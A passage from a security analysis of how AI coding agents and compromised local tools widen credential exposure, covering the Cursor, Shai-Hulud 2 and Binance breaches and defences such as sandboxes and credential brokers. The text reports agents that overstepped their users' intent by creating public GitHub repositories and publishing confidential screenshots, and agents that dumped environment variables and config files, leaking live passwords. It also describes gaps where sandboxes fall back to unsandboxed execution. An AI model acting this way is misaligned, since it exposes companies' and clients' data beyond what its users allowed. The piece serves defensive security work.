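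Agents that run inside online services cause the same confusion. Markovic reports figures from Nudge Security, which tracks the AI tools its customers use. Some platforms give each agent its own account, but agents often use the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them, or a shared team connection. Nudge Security told its readers that their logs show the employee, not the agent.

Among customers with at least one such agent, the median organization had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own permission system to check. Nudge Security sells this kind of monitoring, and its customers aren't a random sample, so the figures are only a rough guide to other workplaces.

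Nudge Security also found other services connected to Anthropic's products in 74% of organizations and to OpenAI's in 67%. Most of these connections were OAuth grants, which an employee creates by clicking "allow". The data then moves directly between two cloud services without crossing the company's network, where monitoring tools could inspect it. The only record available to the company may therefore be the log kept by the service that holds the data.

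### What a token's scope covers

A token's scope is the set of actions and records it is valid for. People can easily confuse scope with a connector's settings, which determine only what the connector requests.

Suppose the developer sets up the ticket-tracker connector for a project called Checkout. The connector adds the project's name to every search, so the agent receives only Checkout tickets. But the developer created the token from a personal account that can open 12 projects, including one where colleagues report security flaws. If the tracker gave the token the same access as the account, the token works for all 12 projects.

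An attacker who uses the token without the connector can leave out the project's name, because the restriction was in the connector's code. The developer would have had no reason to notice, since the agent never showed a ticket from the other 11 projects. The file-system server's folder setting is similar in that the operating system doesn't enforce it.

Many services let users limit a token by type of action, such as reading tickets but not editing them. An attacker with a read-only token can't delete tickets, but may still be able to read them in every project. Limiting a token to particular records is a separate setting, which not every service offers. GitHub's older "classic" personal access tokens can cover every repository the owner can open, while its newer fine-grained tokens can be limited to selected repositories.

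A token's access can also change after the developer creates it. If the service checks the owner's current permissions at each request, a token for "everything this account can see" can access any new project the owner is added to. But a token doesn't always lose access when its owner does. Nudge Security warns that an agent may keep the same access after its creator changes roles, and that OAuth grants often remain after the employee stops using the tool.

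Pogorelec (2026) describes a similar problem in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, where dormant agents keep their credentials and access to company systems. A connector that the developer tried once and forgot can therefore be as useful to an attacker as one in daily use, and may be more useful because nobody is likely to notice odd results from it.

### Service accounts shared by a team

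A service account belongs to a program or team rather than one person. Teams often create one so that a connector keeps working when somebody leaves. If everyone on the team puts the same account's token on their laptop, the account must have access to everything that any of them needs.

Suppose eight developers each work on two projects, with no overlap. If each developer has a personal token limited to those projects, a compromised laptop would expose two projects. A shared account needs access to all 16, so a compromised laptop holding a copy of its token would expose all of them. With a copy on every laptop, the same token can also be stolen from eight places instead of one.

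When eight colleagues share one token, the log records all their requests under the same name, such as "ticket-bot". If an attacker copies the token and uses it elsewhere, the security team can't tell from that name which laptop it came from, and may have to examine all eight. A former colleague may also still have a copy. Replacing the token would make that copy useless, but it would interrupt everyone's work until all eight had the new one, so the team has a reason to put it off.

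Sharing service accounts causes these problems, and it isn't necessary. If each agent had its own account, with access to only the projects it works on, its requests would no longer appear in the log under its owner's name.

### Screenshots that coding agents published

In 2026, agents also exposed company data without any attacker controlling a tool. In the larger case, developers at over 300 organizations posted more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, according to *PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow published on 29 September.

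The developers had asked their agents to change a program's appearance and show reviewers pictures from before and after the change. Reviewers look at such changes in a pull request, a page where a developer proposes new code. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that GitHub let people add pictures to this page through a browser, but its command-line program could only add text. Agents working from the command line got around this by putting the pictures in a public repository and linking to them.

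An agent at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees published a utility company's billing records in this way. Pictures from a financial services firm showed its treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill within a week and used it on every task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features months from release.

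In about a third of the organizations, developers used gitshot, a small open-source program that puts screenshots online for reviewers. Agents at several of the larger organizations had found it by themselves.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, using a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent concluded that GitHub would not show reviewers pictures from a private repository, "so I created a new public repo". In its written reasoning, the agent also mentioned a requirement that the private repository contain only the game's page. Many real projects have no such rule, so the test may slightly exaggerate how readily an agent would look for another place to put the pictures. But the agent expected pictures in any private repository to appear broken, so it might have created the public one even without the rule.

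The test is good evidence that an agent can publish private material without being asked. It can't show that agents rather than people posted all 13,000 images, particularly those from gitshot, which people can also run.

The total counts images that anyone could download and doesn't measure how many people did. The average is roughly 40 images per organization, but the software vendor alone accounts for over a thousand. The exact number of organizations appears to be 343, based on the headline of Corvin's *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (2026).

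Glow began notifying the organizations on 9 September. The billing records were still online when it contacted the manufacturer. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, notes that Glow didn't name the organizations. Outsiders therefore can't check Glow's account of a particular case with the company concerned.

In 93% of cases, the pictures were in a repository under an employee's own username, and the employee may not have known the repository existed. A company that searched only its own GitHub organization would have missed these pictures, and scanners that look for passwords in text would not have detected passwords shown in a picture.

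The cause was again a login that allowed more than the task required. To prepare a pull request, an agent needs to read and change one private repository. These agents could also create public repositories in the developer's personal account, because the developer's login allowed it. A token limited to the private repository would have been much safer but inconvenient, because the agents could not have shown the pictures.

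### An agent without its configuration file

In the other case, Udinmwen reported in *'I leaked secrets'* (22 November 2026) that an AI coding assistant had disclosed live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's variables instead.

A program can ask the operating system for one environment variable by name or for the whole set. An agent that doesn't know a setting's name can find it quickly by listing everything, as a human programmer might. But the full list can also include the password for a live database, which then normally enters the conversation even if the task didn't require it.

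Udinmwen also describes an assistant that admitted leaking production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over 10 sessions. Such a token might give access to staff records unrelated to code review. The repetition fits Udinmwen's point that agents lack institutional memory. An agent warned in one session may start the next without the warning, unless someone has saved it where the agent will read it.

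This is much thinner evidence than the screenshots. An account of particular sessions can't show how often agents do this, and an agent may be wrong about what it admits to doing, so an investigator would need to check its admission against the recorded tool calls. "Leaked" can also mean either that a credential reached only the model's context, as in Chen and colleagues' study, or that strangers could read it.

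### Helpful agents and compromised tools

Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) reports survey findings that it was becoming "operationally common" for agents to exceed their intended limits. In the screenshot case, the agents exceeded what their users intended, which no software was configured to check, but they probably stayed within the permissions that GitHub enforced.

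*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, collects reported failures of this kind. One category covers exposed information, such as customer records made public and secrets that an agent printed. A larger category, with 137 incidents, covers damaged systems, lost money and unauthorized actions. This suggests that exposure is not the most common kind of failure in the collection, but the breakdown is unreliable because the text gives 19 incidents of financial harm and the chart shows 10.

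In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) compares agents to employees who cause harm from inside a company. US government agencies define an insider threat by a person's access, not intent, and McDaniel argues that agents now have that access. The comparison fits both cases because the agents were trying to finish ordinary tasks and the harm depended on what their users' accounts allowed.

A compromised formatter running under the same account could use the same GitHub login, or read the same variables if the host passed them on. The two cases therefore show what such a process could reach, but not whether attackers have taken over local tools to reach company records, or how often that happens.

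The safeguards also differ. An approval prompt might have stopped an agent from creating a public repository, but it would not stop a compromised formatter from doing so.

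## How one command execution leads to a larger breach

A compromised formatter gives an attacker access to one laptop's files and connections. The breach can spread to other systems because some of those files contain credentials for them, and those systems may hold more credentials.

### Reach as a closure

A compromised program's full reach includes everything it can read or use directly, plus everything it can access with the credentials it finds there. If the newly accessible systems contain more credentials, its reach also includes whatever those give access to, and so on until the credentials add nothing new.

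In symbols, R₀ is everything the process can read or use at the start, and each later set is the previous one plus whatever its credentials open:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ opens(Rₙ)

Here opens(Rₙ) means all the systems and records that the credentials in Rₙ give access to. Rₙ is complete when Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ, and mathematicians call this final set the closure of R₀. The procedure has to end because no round removes anything and a company has a limited number of systems. Trying the credentials in a different order changes how soon each system joins the set, but not the final set.

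### The count on the invented laptop

Before the developer installed the agent, any program running under the developer's account could read two credentials, the cloud key and the source-repository token. The agent's configuration added the database password and the ticket-tracker token, and its transcripts added the two pasted credentials. The formatter can therefore read all six credentials without contacting another system.

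The seventh credential is in the ticket tracker, not on the laptop. Suppose that during an outage last year, a colleague pasted the login for a test server into a ticket so that others could help, and nobody removed it. An attacker can use the ticket-tracker token to read that ticket.

| Round | What the attacker can newly read or use | New credentials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The home folder, with the agent's configuration and transcripts | Cloud key, repository token, database password, tracker token, two pasted credentials | 6 |
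| First | The cloud account, source code, database and tickets, and whatever the pasted credentials open | Test-server login | 7 |
| Second | The test server | None | 7 |

The example assumes that the cloud account, source code and database contain no credentials, which keeps the count small. This is probably optimistic, because GitGuardian often finds secrets in companies' internal repositories.

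The ticket is realistic. About 28% of the leaks in GitGuardian's 2025 data began entirely outside source code, in programs that teams use for messages, tickets and shared notes, such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. According to a partner-contributed summary in The Hacker News, GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the secrets found only in such programs as critical, compared with 43.7% for leaks found only in code. People paste credentials there when something has broken and a colleague needs access at once. The 28% is a share of leaks, so it doesn't show how many tickets contain a password.

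An old ticket may be as useful to an attacker as a new one. More than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

The numbers in the laptop example are invented, and counting credentials ignores large differences in the access they give. A pasted credential may have expired. The cloud key might give access to one folder of test files or to every customer record the company has. A laptop with one administrator's key can be more dangerous than one with fifty keys for a search service.

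The closure includes everything an attacker could reach, which is usually more than a real attacker does. A service may ask for a second proof of identity or refuse connections from an unfamiliar network, and the company may notice the intrusion after the first round. But the owner's estimate of the closure can also be too low, because it leaves out credentials the owner doesn't know about, such as one that an agent printed into a transcript.

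Some credentials also give an attacker access to others. If the developer cancelled the ticket-tracker token, the total would fall from seven to five, because the attacker could no longer open the ticket containing the test-server login. Cancelling the database password would remove only that password.

### How the Cursor breach began

In October 2026 an attacker followed a chain of this kind at the code editor company Cursor. The breach began with an access key rather than a local tool. Cursor had issued the key to Fireworks, a supplier that sells access to open AI models.

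*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compiles a timeline from the public notices of the companies involved. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read environment variables used in some customers' evaluation jobs, including API keys and tokens that the customers had stored with Fireworks as secrets. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials.

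Cursor writes that Fireworks exposed the key but does not say where the key was stored. It may have been among those environment variables, but Fireworks later found that the attacker had also reached other customer secrets and datasets.

Cursor had used the key to share agent traces with Fireworks under the arrangement that let unredacted credentials leave Cursor's systems. The attacker then moved through those systems in several steps.

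| What the attacker used | What it opened |
|---|---|
| The key issued to Fireworks | A read-only store of agent traces |
| Unredacted credentials in the traces | Some of the online business tools that Cursor's staff used |
| Access to those tools | Archived source code, customer support data, emails, usage figures, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to support |
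| A credential from Cursor's exposed internal data | The cache that supplies extensions to Cursor users |

The first key could only read data, but that data contained credentials with permissions of their own, which the attacker could use to enter other systems. An attacker who starts with a read-only credential may therefore end up able to do more than read.

In its account, Cursor doesn't say whose credentials gave access to the business tools. At least one presumably belonged to somebody at Cursor, since a customer's API key would not normally work for the company's internal tools. The traces could have included work by Cursor's own staff.

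The support data is much like the ticket on the invented laptop. Users had sent credentials to the support team, presumably to get help with a problem, and they stayed in the records. Cursor has not published which stolen credential let the attacker change the extension cache, so it is unclear whether the support messages contributed to that last step.

### The malicious Claude Code extension

On 29 October the attacker used this last credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the cache. They appeared under the real extension's name, and anyone who installed or updated the extension could receive one. Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day lists the period of exposure as about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time.

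The altered extension collected details about the machine and its user, such as the account name, the public network address and the names of environment variables. It also tried to enable remote login so the attacker could return later. This would have failed on most Windows and macOS computers because enabling remote login requires administrator rights, which Cursor normally doesn't have, and because the malicious code contained errors.

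Even when the login attempt failed, the extension reported the machine's details to the attacker and left behind scripts that could keep running after the user removed the extension. Cursor therefore told affected users to replace every credential accessible from the machine, using a different, trusted computer. The company hosting the attacker's server has since taken it offline.

The first notice named only version 2.1.313 of the extension. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) points out that Cursor later added 2.1.312. A developer with 2.1.312 who read only the first notice could have wrongly concluded that their machine was safe.

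Through this extension, a breach that began at a supplier reached developers' own machines, where the code ran as part of a program they had chosen to install. If the remote login had worked, the attacker would have gained access to credentials unrelated to Fireworks or the original traces, and could have used them to reach further systems from each affected machine.

### How far the Cursor breach spread

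Cursor reports that the attacker obtained agent traces from fewer than 0.05% of users, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one customer can be a company with many users. Cursor's notices don't give the total number of users or customers, so outsiders can't convert the percentages into counts.

Up to 5,000 users may have received the malicious extension, based on the number who requested particular stored versions on 29 October. The remote login probably worked on far fewer machines.

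The attacker did not obtain customers' code repositories, live requests to Cursor, or the prompts or code of people using Privacy Mode. The editor and its official updates were also safe, because Cursor releases them from a separate code-hosting system that the attacker never entered. Cursor checked all the other extensions in its marketplace and found them authentic.

Anthropic's own extension was also unaffected. According to Rojas, Microsoft said that neither its Visual Studio marketplace nor Claude Code's official npm package distributed the malicious copies. Open VSX, the public collection that supplies extensions to Cursor's marketplace, never contained them either. A developer who checked the extension at its original source would have found nothing wrong.

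Most of these findings come from Cursor, which has an interest in showing that the damage was limited. But the company hired outside forensic experts, and independent researchers analysed the extension. Cursor's account also includes embarrassing details, such as the credentials in the support data, which makes it more believable.

Cursor last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked it. By then the company had switched off some of its services as a precaution, which temporarily disrupted parts of its product. It replaced the exposed credentials and then all the others in use across its internal systems, even where it had no evidence of exposure. This was sensible because, after several rounds of theft, it is hard to be sure that a list of exposed credentials is complete.

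David describes two other companies that trace incidents to Fireworks. At Uber, an attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read data from drivers' licences without triggering Uber's alerts. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, found that the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI. No public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

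### What Shai-Hulud 2 collected

The Shai-Hulud 2 malware of November 2025 took credentials directly from the machines it infected, so figures from that attack are a closer comparison to the formatter's case. GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences of secrets on the 6,943 compromised machines, or about 42 per machine. These included only 33,185 distinct secrets, since many were copies.

On average, each working secret appeared in eight places on the same machine, according to The Hacker News. These included projects' environment files, saved command history, editor settings and files left over from building software. The extra copies don't give an attacker more access, since every copy of a key opens the same systems, but they make that access harder to remove. An owner who deletes a key from a settings file probably still has it in several other places, and only cancelling the key makes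 all the copies useless.

The published totals also suggest that machines shared credentials. If 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than a hundred, the counts for each machine must add up to over 60,000, about twice the number of distinct secrets. Either many secrets were on more than one machine, or the counts include copies of the same secret on one machine. Companies often give the same credentials to several build servers, so sharing would be unsurprising.

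Build servers, which automatically test and package software, made up 59% of the infected machines. They can be a bigger worry for a company than laptops because they may hold credentials for publishing its software or changing its live systems.

The attackers also used some of the tokens they stole to create GitHub repositories, where they posted the stolen credentials. One victim's access therefore helped them distribute other victims' secrets. Other thieves could then have used those secrets too.

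GitGuardian's data covers only the secrets found on the machines. Nobody has published the full set of credentials an attacker could eventually reach from each machine, because finding it would require using the stolen credentials to enter other people's systems. The 33,185 secrets in the data are comparable to the six on the hypothetical laptop, before the attacker opens the ticket tracker and finds a seventh.

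### The Binance theft

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, in the best-known case of attackers using a company's own AI tool to move between machines. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) retells Binance's 3 November report, which describes five months of preparation.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched online for an AI coding tool and clicked a malicious advertisement. The engineer downloaded an altered installer for Homebrew, a program many developers use to install other software. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team.

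A closure of credentials doesn't include information about which colleagues are worth targeting. Binance could stop the attackers from using a stolen password by replacing it, but it couldn't take back this information.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a legitimate recruitment site. After interviews for a job at a company that didn't exist, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware to a work computer. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the malware replaced a real development tool with a malicious version that could take commands from the attackers. This put the attackers in much the same position as they have on the invented laptop with its compromised formatter.

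On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), they found a token on one device with permission to deploy containers, which let its holder start programs on the company's servers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, they moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets.

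The attackers apparently never copied the wallets' private keys. Binance reported in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that it had found no evidence that any had leaked. Access to the signing service, which could use the keys, was enough to steal the money. A process's reach therefore has to include what it can use as well as what it can read.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the only new element in the attack was Binance's own AI tool, not any AI the attackers had, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The other steps used a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a token with too many permissions, and "none of it required a model".

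Segal's description fits the public findings, but those findings don't show whether the attackers gave the AI tool instructions, took credentials from it or used a connection it already had. The tool may not have been the kind of local process an agent starts on a laptop. Binance's findings are preliminary, and the company plans an outside review but hasn't given a date.

The evidence only partly supports Landymore's headline, which attributes the theft to "vibe coding", or programming by describing the desired result to an AI. An engineer's search for an AI coding tool led to the June infection, but a fake installer for any popular program could have done the same. Binance then replaced that computer, and the attackers had to start again with the job interview. Writing code with AI played no reported part in the later steps.

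### What agents add

Malware running in a user's account has always been able to read that user's secrets. In the hypothetical laptop example, the formatter could have stolen the cloud key before the developer installed an agent. Shai-Hulud 2 found its secrets by reading ordinary files, and most of the Binance attack would have been possible ten years ago. A sceptic could reasonably argue that a compromised local tool is therefore ordinary malware, and that the presence of an agent on the same machine is a coincidence.

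The objection is correct that installing an agent doesn't give the formatter permission to open any file it couldn't open before. But installing one can change how much those files contain and what their contents give access to.

On the invented laptop, the agent raises the total from two credentials to seven. The size of this increase depends heavily on how the developer worked before. If they had already saved the database password in a database program and the ticket-tracker token in a command-line program, the total without the agent would have been five, because the attacker could also have reached the test-server login in the ticket. The agent would then add only the two credentials in its transcripts. Measuring the effect of agents therefore requires comparing the totals with and without the agent, not just counting everything in its configuration.

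Some of the new credentials are keys that few developers needed before they had agents to use them. The Hacker News reports that in 2025 leaks of keys for Brave Search, which gives programs access to web searches, rose by 1,255%, and leaks of keys for Firecrawl, a web-reading service, rose by 796%. These percentages are large because both services started from small numbers, and most of these keys are worth much less to a thief than a database password.

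Transcripts are a more significant addition. Developers' computers have long kept a history of commands, which can include passwords, and Shai-Hulud 2 found secrets there too. But command history normally records only what the user typed, while a transcript also includes the output. The Cursor breach is the best evidence that this matters, because the credentials used to access the company's business tools came from agent traces. However, those traces were copies that Cursor had shared with a supplier, not files on a laptop.

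An agent also needs connections that work without a person signing in each time. A developer who reads tickets in a browser may have to log in again after a few days, while the connector's token can stay valid for months. This is a difference of degree, since browsers also stay signed in, and infostealers stole login cookies long before they began collecting agents' files. The Binance case is suggestive because an internal AI tool helped the attackers reach two more computers, but without a fuller report nobody can tell whether an older kind of administrative tool would have worked as well.

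Agents can also give attackers more ways into a developer's machine. The developer in the example installed three new programs for the agent to use, and an attacker needs to compromise only one. Attackers have also targeted software made for AI. The Hacker News describes an attack in which compromised packages of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to model providers, collected cloud credentials and access tokens from developers' machines. Those developers might never have installed the library if they hadn't been building with AI.

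The Aoki infostealer now looks for the agent's files, so thieves evidently consider them worth taking. But that doesn't show how much of a victim's eventual loss comes from those files and how much from the browser data Aoki was already stealing.

GitGuardian takes a position between the sceptics and those who treat the problem as new: "AI did not invent secrets sprawl. It accelerated the conditions that make it worse." The conditions it lists include faster releases, more people writing software and more tools running on developers' machines. GitGuardian sells products that find leaked secrets, so it benefits when companies take the trend seriously. Even so, its claim is modest and fits the available data better than the idea that agents have changed nothing.

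Nobody has measured the size of the increase. The Shai-Hulud 2 figures don't separate machines with agents from those without, so they can't show whether people with agents kept more secrets. A researcher with the original data could compare the two groups, but would have to control for how much software people write, since heavy users of agents probably write more and therefore have more credentials for other reasons.

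The increase probably also varies greatly between people. If a developer's cloud key already opens every company system, an agent can add many credentials without giving a thief access to any new ones. The change is much riskier for an analyst or marketer who had no stored keys before connecting an agent to the company's customer records, and who may have less experience protecting keys.

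## Keeping credentials out of a tool's reach

The harm from a compromised tool depends largely on what it could already reach, so users can limit the harm without predicting which tool will be compromised. The restriction OX Security proposed for MCP's SDKs would prevent some compromises, while the measures below reduce what an attacker gains from one. An attacker who controls the formatter on the hypothetical laptop can reach six credentials stored there and a seventh, the test-server login, in a ticket.

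Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found that most of the proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. Those defences would not help here, because the formatter reads files without calling a model. Any limit on it has to come from the operating system or from the services that accept the credentials.

### Isolating a tool

Isolation means running a program where it can't reach other programs' credentials. The developer can create a second account on the laptop that can open the project folder but nothing else in the developer's home folder, and run the formatter under that account. The developer could instead use a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the virtual machine, which has its own complete operating system, as the strongest separation and the most work to set up. macOS and Linux also have lighter sandboxes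 that restrict a single program without a container.

Whichever method the developer chooses, they have to decide which folders, environment variables and network addresses the tool needs. The formatter needs the project folder, no credentials and no network access. The ticket-tracker connector needs its token and the tracker's address, but no project files.

Limits on file access and network access support each other. A tool that can read every file but has no network access has trouble sending out what it finds. But if it can also change files elsewhere on the laptop, it may be able to alter another program that does have network access.

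Anthropic warns that including a large site such as GitHub in the list of sites a program may connect to can let the program send data out, because anyone can open an account there and receive uploads.

*Agent Authenticator* documents escapes from coding agents' sandboxes, and Anthropic has released updates that close gaps in its own sandbox, so sandboxes need patching like any other software.

### What coding agents isolate by default

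A coding agent's sandbox often doesn't cover local MCP tools, even though a user who turns it on could reasonably expect it to.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, it restricts the shell commands that Claude runs, but local MCP servers still run with the user's full access, according to Anthropic. The formatter would therefore be sandboxed if Claude ran it as an ordinary shell command, but not when it's connected as an MCP server. Even sandboxed commands can read the whole computer, including files with credentials, unless the user lists the files to block. They can't connect to any network address until someone, or a classifier in auto mode, approves it.

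OpenAI's Codex has stricter defaults. Its sandbox is on from the start, blocks network access and limits writing mainly to the project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users can also make particular files unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the protection covers the commands Codex runs and the programs those commands start. A local MCP server starts from a configuration entry instead, so the sandbox may not cover it.

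Visual Studio Code can sandbox each local MCP server separately. The user has to turn this on for each server, and it works only on macOS and Linux, according to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*. The settings can block a server from reading named files, but they can't restrict it to a list of allowed files, so the user has to remember every place that holds a credential. Blocking the whole home folder would probably also block any project stored inside it.

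Turning on this sandbox also makes Visual Studio Code approve the server's tool calls automatically, because the server "runs in a controlled environment". This is reasonable for a formatter, which can at worst damage the project's files. It is a bad tradeoff for the ticket-tracker connector, because a sandbox that lets it reach the tracker doesn't stop it from deleting tickets, and the user no longer gets a prompt first.

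Docker Sandboxes runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine, but local stdio servers that the user registers with its gateway run on the laptop, outside the sandbox. Docker's *MCP gateway* warns that these servers can access the laptop's files and network, and recommends using only trusted commands.

To cover everything at once, Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox runtime. The runtime is a separate program, still a research preview, that applies the same kind of operating-system limits to any process. A developer could also use it to wrap a single MCP server, such as the formatter.

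### The laptop with isolated tools

Putting the agent and its tools in one container is simpler than isolating each tool, but it doesn't isolate them from each other. If the developer brings the agent's settings folder into the container to keep old sessions, the formatter can read the four credentials in the configuration and transcripts, and use the tracker token to find the test-server login. OpenAI similarly warns that when Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project could steal anything inside, including Codex's own credentials.

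| How the tools run | Credentials a compromised formatter can reach |
|---|---|
| Directly in the developer's account | 7 |
| The same, with only the agent's shell commands in a sandbox | 7 |
| Agent and tools together in one container, with the agent's settings folder | 5 |
| Formatter alone in a container, with the project folder and no network | 0 |

The figure of zero holds only if the project folder contains no credentials. It may contain some if Claude Code has saved an approved command that includes a password. Redacting the transcripts would lower the figure of five to three.

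The other two tools can't be kept away from all credentials this way, because each needs one of its own. A compromised ticket-tracker connector could also reach the test-server login through the ticket.

### What stops working in a sandbox

Some common programs fail in a sandbox. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, and on macOS neither does Git over SSH, a common way to send code to a repository. Most database programs also fail because they try to connect directly, while the sandbox only lets traffic out through a proxy, which forwards requests for other programs. A developer may have to spend an afternoon finding out which of a project's commands need an exception.

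When a command fails in the sandbox, the usual remedy is to exclude it, which lets it run with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that an exclusion can allow more than it appears to, because if the excluded command runs a script in the project, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. A developer who excludes enough commands to make everything work may have little protection left.

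An agent can also keep running commands when its sandbox fails to start. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing. The sandbox doesn't support Windows outside the Linux subsystem, so commands run unsandboxed there too. Companies can set Claude Code not to start without the sandbox, but then developers on unsupported machines can't use it.

### How a credential broker works

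Isolation can't remove a credential that the tool needs for its work. A credential broker holds such a credential outside the tool's sandbox and adds it to the tool's outgoing requests.

Lens' *Credential Bindings* and Docker's *Manage credentials* describe much the same sequence. For the ticket-tracker connector, it would work like this:

1. The connector starts with a meaningless placeholder instead of its token. It writes a request to the tracker in the normal way, with the placeholder where the token would go.
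2. The request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks whether the destination is on the approved list and which credential belongs to it.
4. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do this because the sandbox trusts certificates made for this purpose, so the connector accepts the proxy as the other end of its encrypted connection.
5. The proxy puts the real token in place of the placeholder, opens a new encrypted connection to the real tracker and forwards the request.
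6. The tracker's answer returns through the proxy to the connector.

The connector receives the tickets without ever holding the token. If an attacker makes it send a request to another server, the proxy adds no token for that address, so that server receives at most the placeholder.

A secrets manager protects a credential in storage but doesn't by itself keep it out of a tool's reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code run by an agent can still read a stored secret once another program has placed it in the environment, and recommends a broker for third-party services where possible. A broker also keeps the credential away from the program that uses it.

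Several companies offer brokers. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes one for the company's hosted sandboxes, and Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the machine where Claude works. Claude Code can also do this locally by giving shell commands a placeholder for each credential the user lists, but this covers only sandboxed commands, so it doesn't help with local MCP servers.

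Setting up a broker takes some care. Claude Code's broker depends on an experimental setting for decrypting traffic. Users can also write a search pattern to mark the secret part of a file, but on Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and leaves the real file readable. On macOS, commands can't read a listed file at all, so programs that use it to log in stop working inside the sandbox.

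### A test with sixteen probes

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer, Corvic. On 27 September 2026, they ran code inside Corvic's sandbox in two experiments, each with access to one outside service, and checked whether the code could use the service without finding its credential.

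All 16 checks, or probes, produced the results written down for them beforehand. A request to GitHub succeeded and returned the account's identity, although the code that sent it contained no credential. This showed that the connection worked, which mattered because a sandbox with no working connection would also have leaked nothing.

The other probes checked for the credential in places where it shouldn't be. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables appeared to contain a secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed. The researchers also sent requests to three websites that return a copy of whatever they receive, and the copies contained no credential. When the code contacted OpenAI's service while it had access to GitHub, the service replied that the request had no login details, so the broker had not sent OpenAI the GitHub credential. Two addresses from which cloud machines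 can obtain credentials did not respond.

In the other experiment, the economic-data service FRED rejected the request because Corvic's broker put the key in the header instead of the web address, where FRED requires it. The researchers scored this separately because the connection failed without leaking a credential. The failure is a realistic example of the work involved in setting up a broker, which has to follow each service's rules for receiving a key.

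The researchers chose the 16 probes deliberately rather than at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the broker fails. Even a random sample of 16 would be too small, because a broker that failed 17% of such probes would pass all 16 about one time in 20 (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

More importantly, nobody attacked the system. The researchers didn't test what happens when a website redirects a request, when a token needs renewal, or when an attacker controls an approved destination. Their searches could have missed a credential in an unfamiliar format, and they didn't check how the vault stores secrets or keeps customers' secrets separate. The test is good evidence that the basic mechanism works for one GitHub connection, but an outside team would still need to try to break it.

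### Connections that a tool can use but not copy

A compromised connector behind a broker can still send requests for tickets, and the broker will add the token to each one. The attacker can't take the token to another computer, so the access ends when the connector stops, but until then the attacker can do anything the token allows. The same is true of SSH keys in Docker's sandboxes, where a program can have the laptop sign with a private key but can't read or copy it. The Binance attackers apparently used the company's signing service in the same way.

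Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. They judged that a broker reduces the danger of a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the danger of a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions about the company's own product, not measurements, but the ranking makes sense because a broker doesn't change what a token allows. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate, fixed rules for which requests may pass, and human approval for actions such as deletion and bulk export.

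Suppose each tool on the laptop has its own container and a broker holds the ticket-tracker token. A compromised connector can no longer copy the token, but it can still fetch the ticket containing the test-server login, because the broker protects the token in outgoing requests and doesn't inspect the responses. The database tool still has its password, since these brokers handle web requests and most database programs don't use web requests.

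A broker helps much less without isolation. If the formatter runs directly in the developer's account, the broker removes only the tracker token from the formatter's reach, so the total falls only from seven to six. The formatter may be able to read the ticket by sending its own requests through the broker. The broker's own storage may also be exposed. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker keeps the secrets in a file that any program running as the user can read.

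### 1Password's sign-in for agents

The password manager 1Password has applied the same idea to websites. In July 2026 it launched 1Password for Claude, which lets Claude log in to a site without seeing the password. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports that the user sees which login Claude is requesting and why, and approves it with a fingerprint or similar check.

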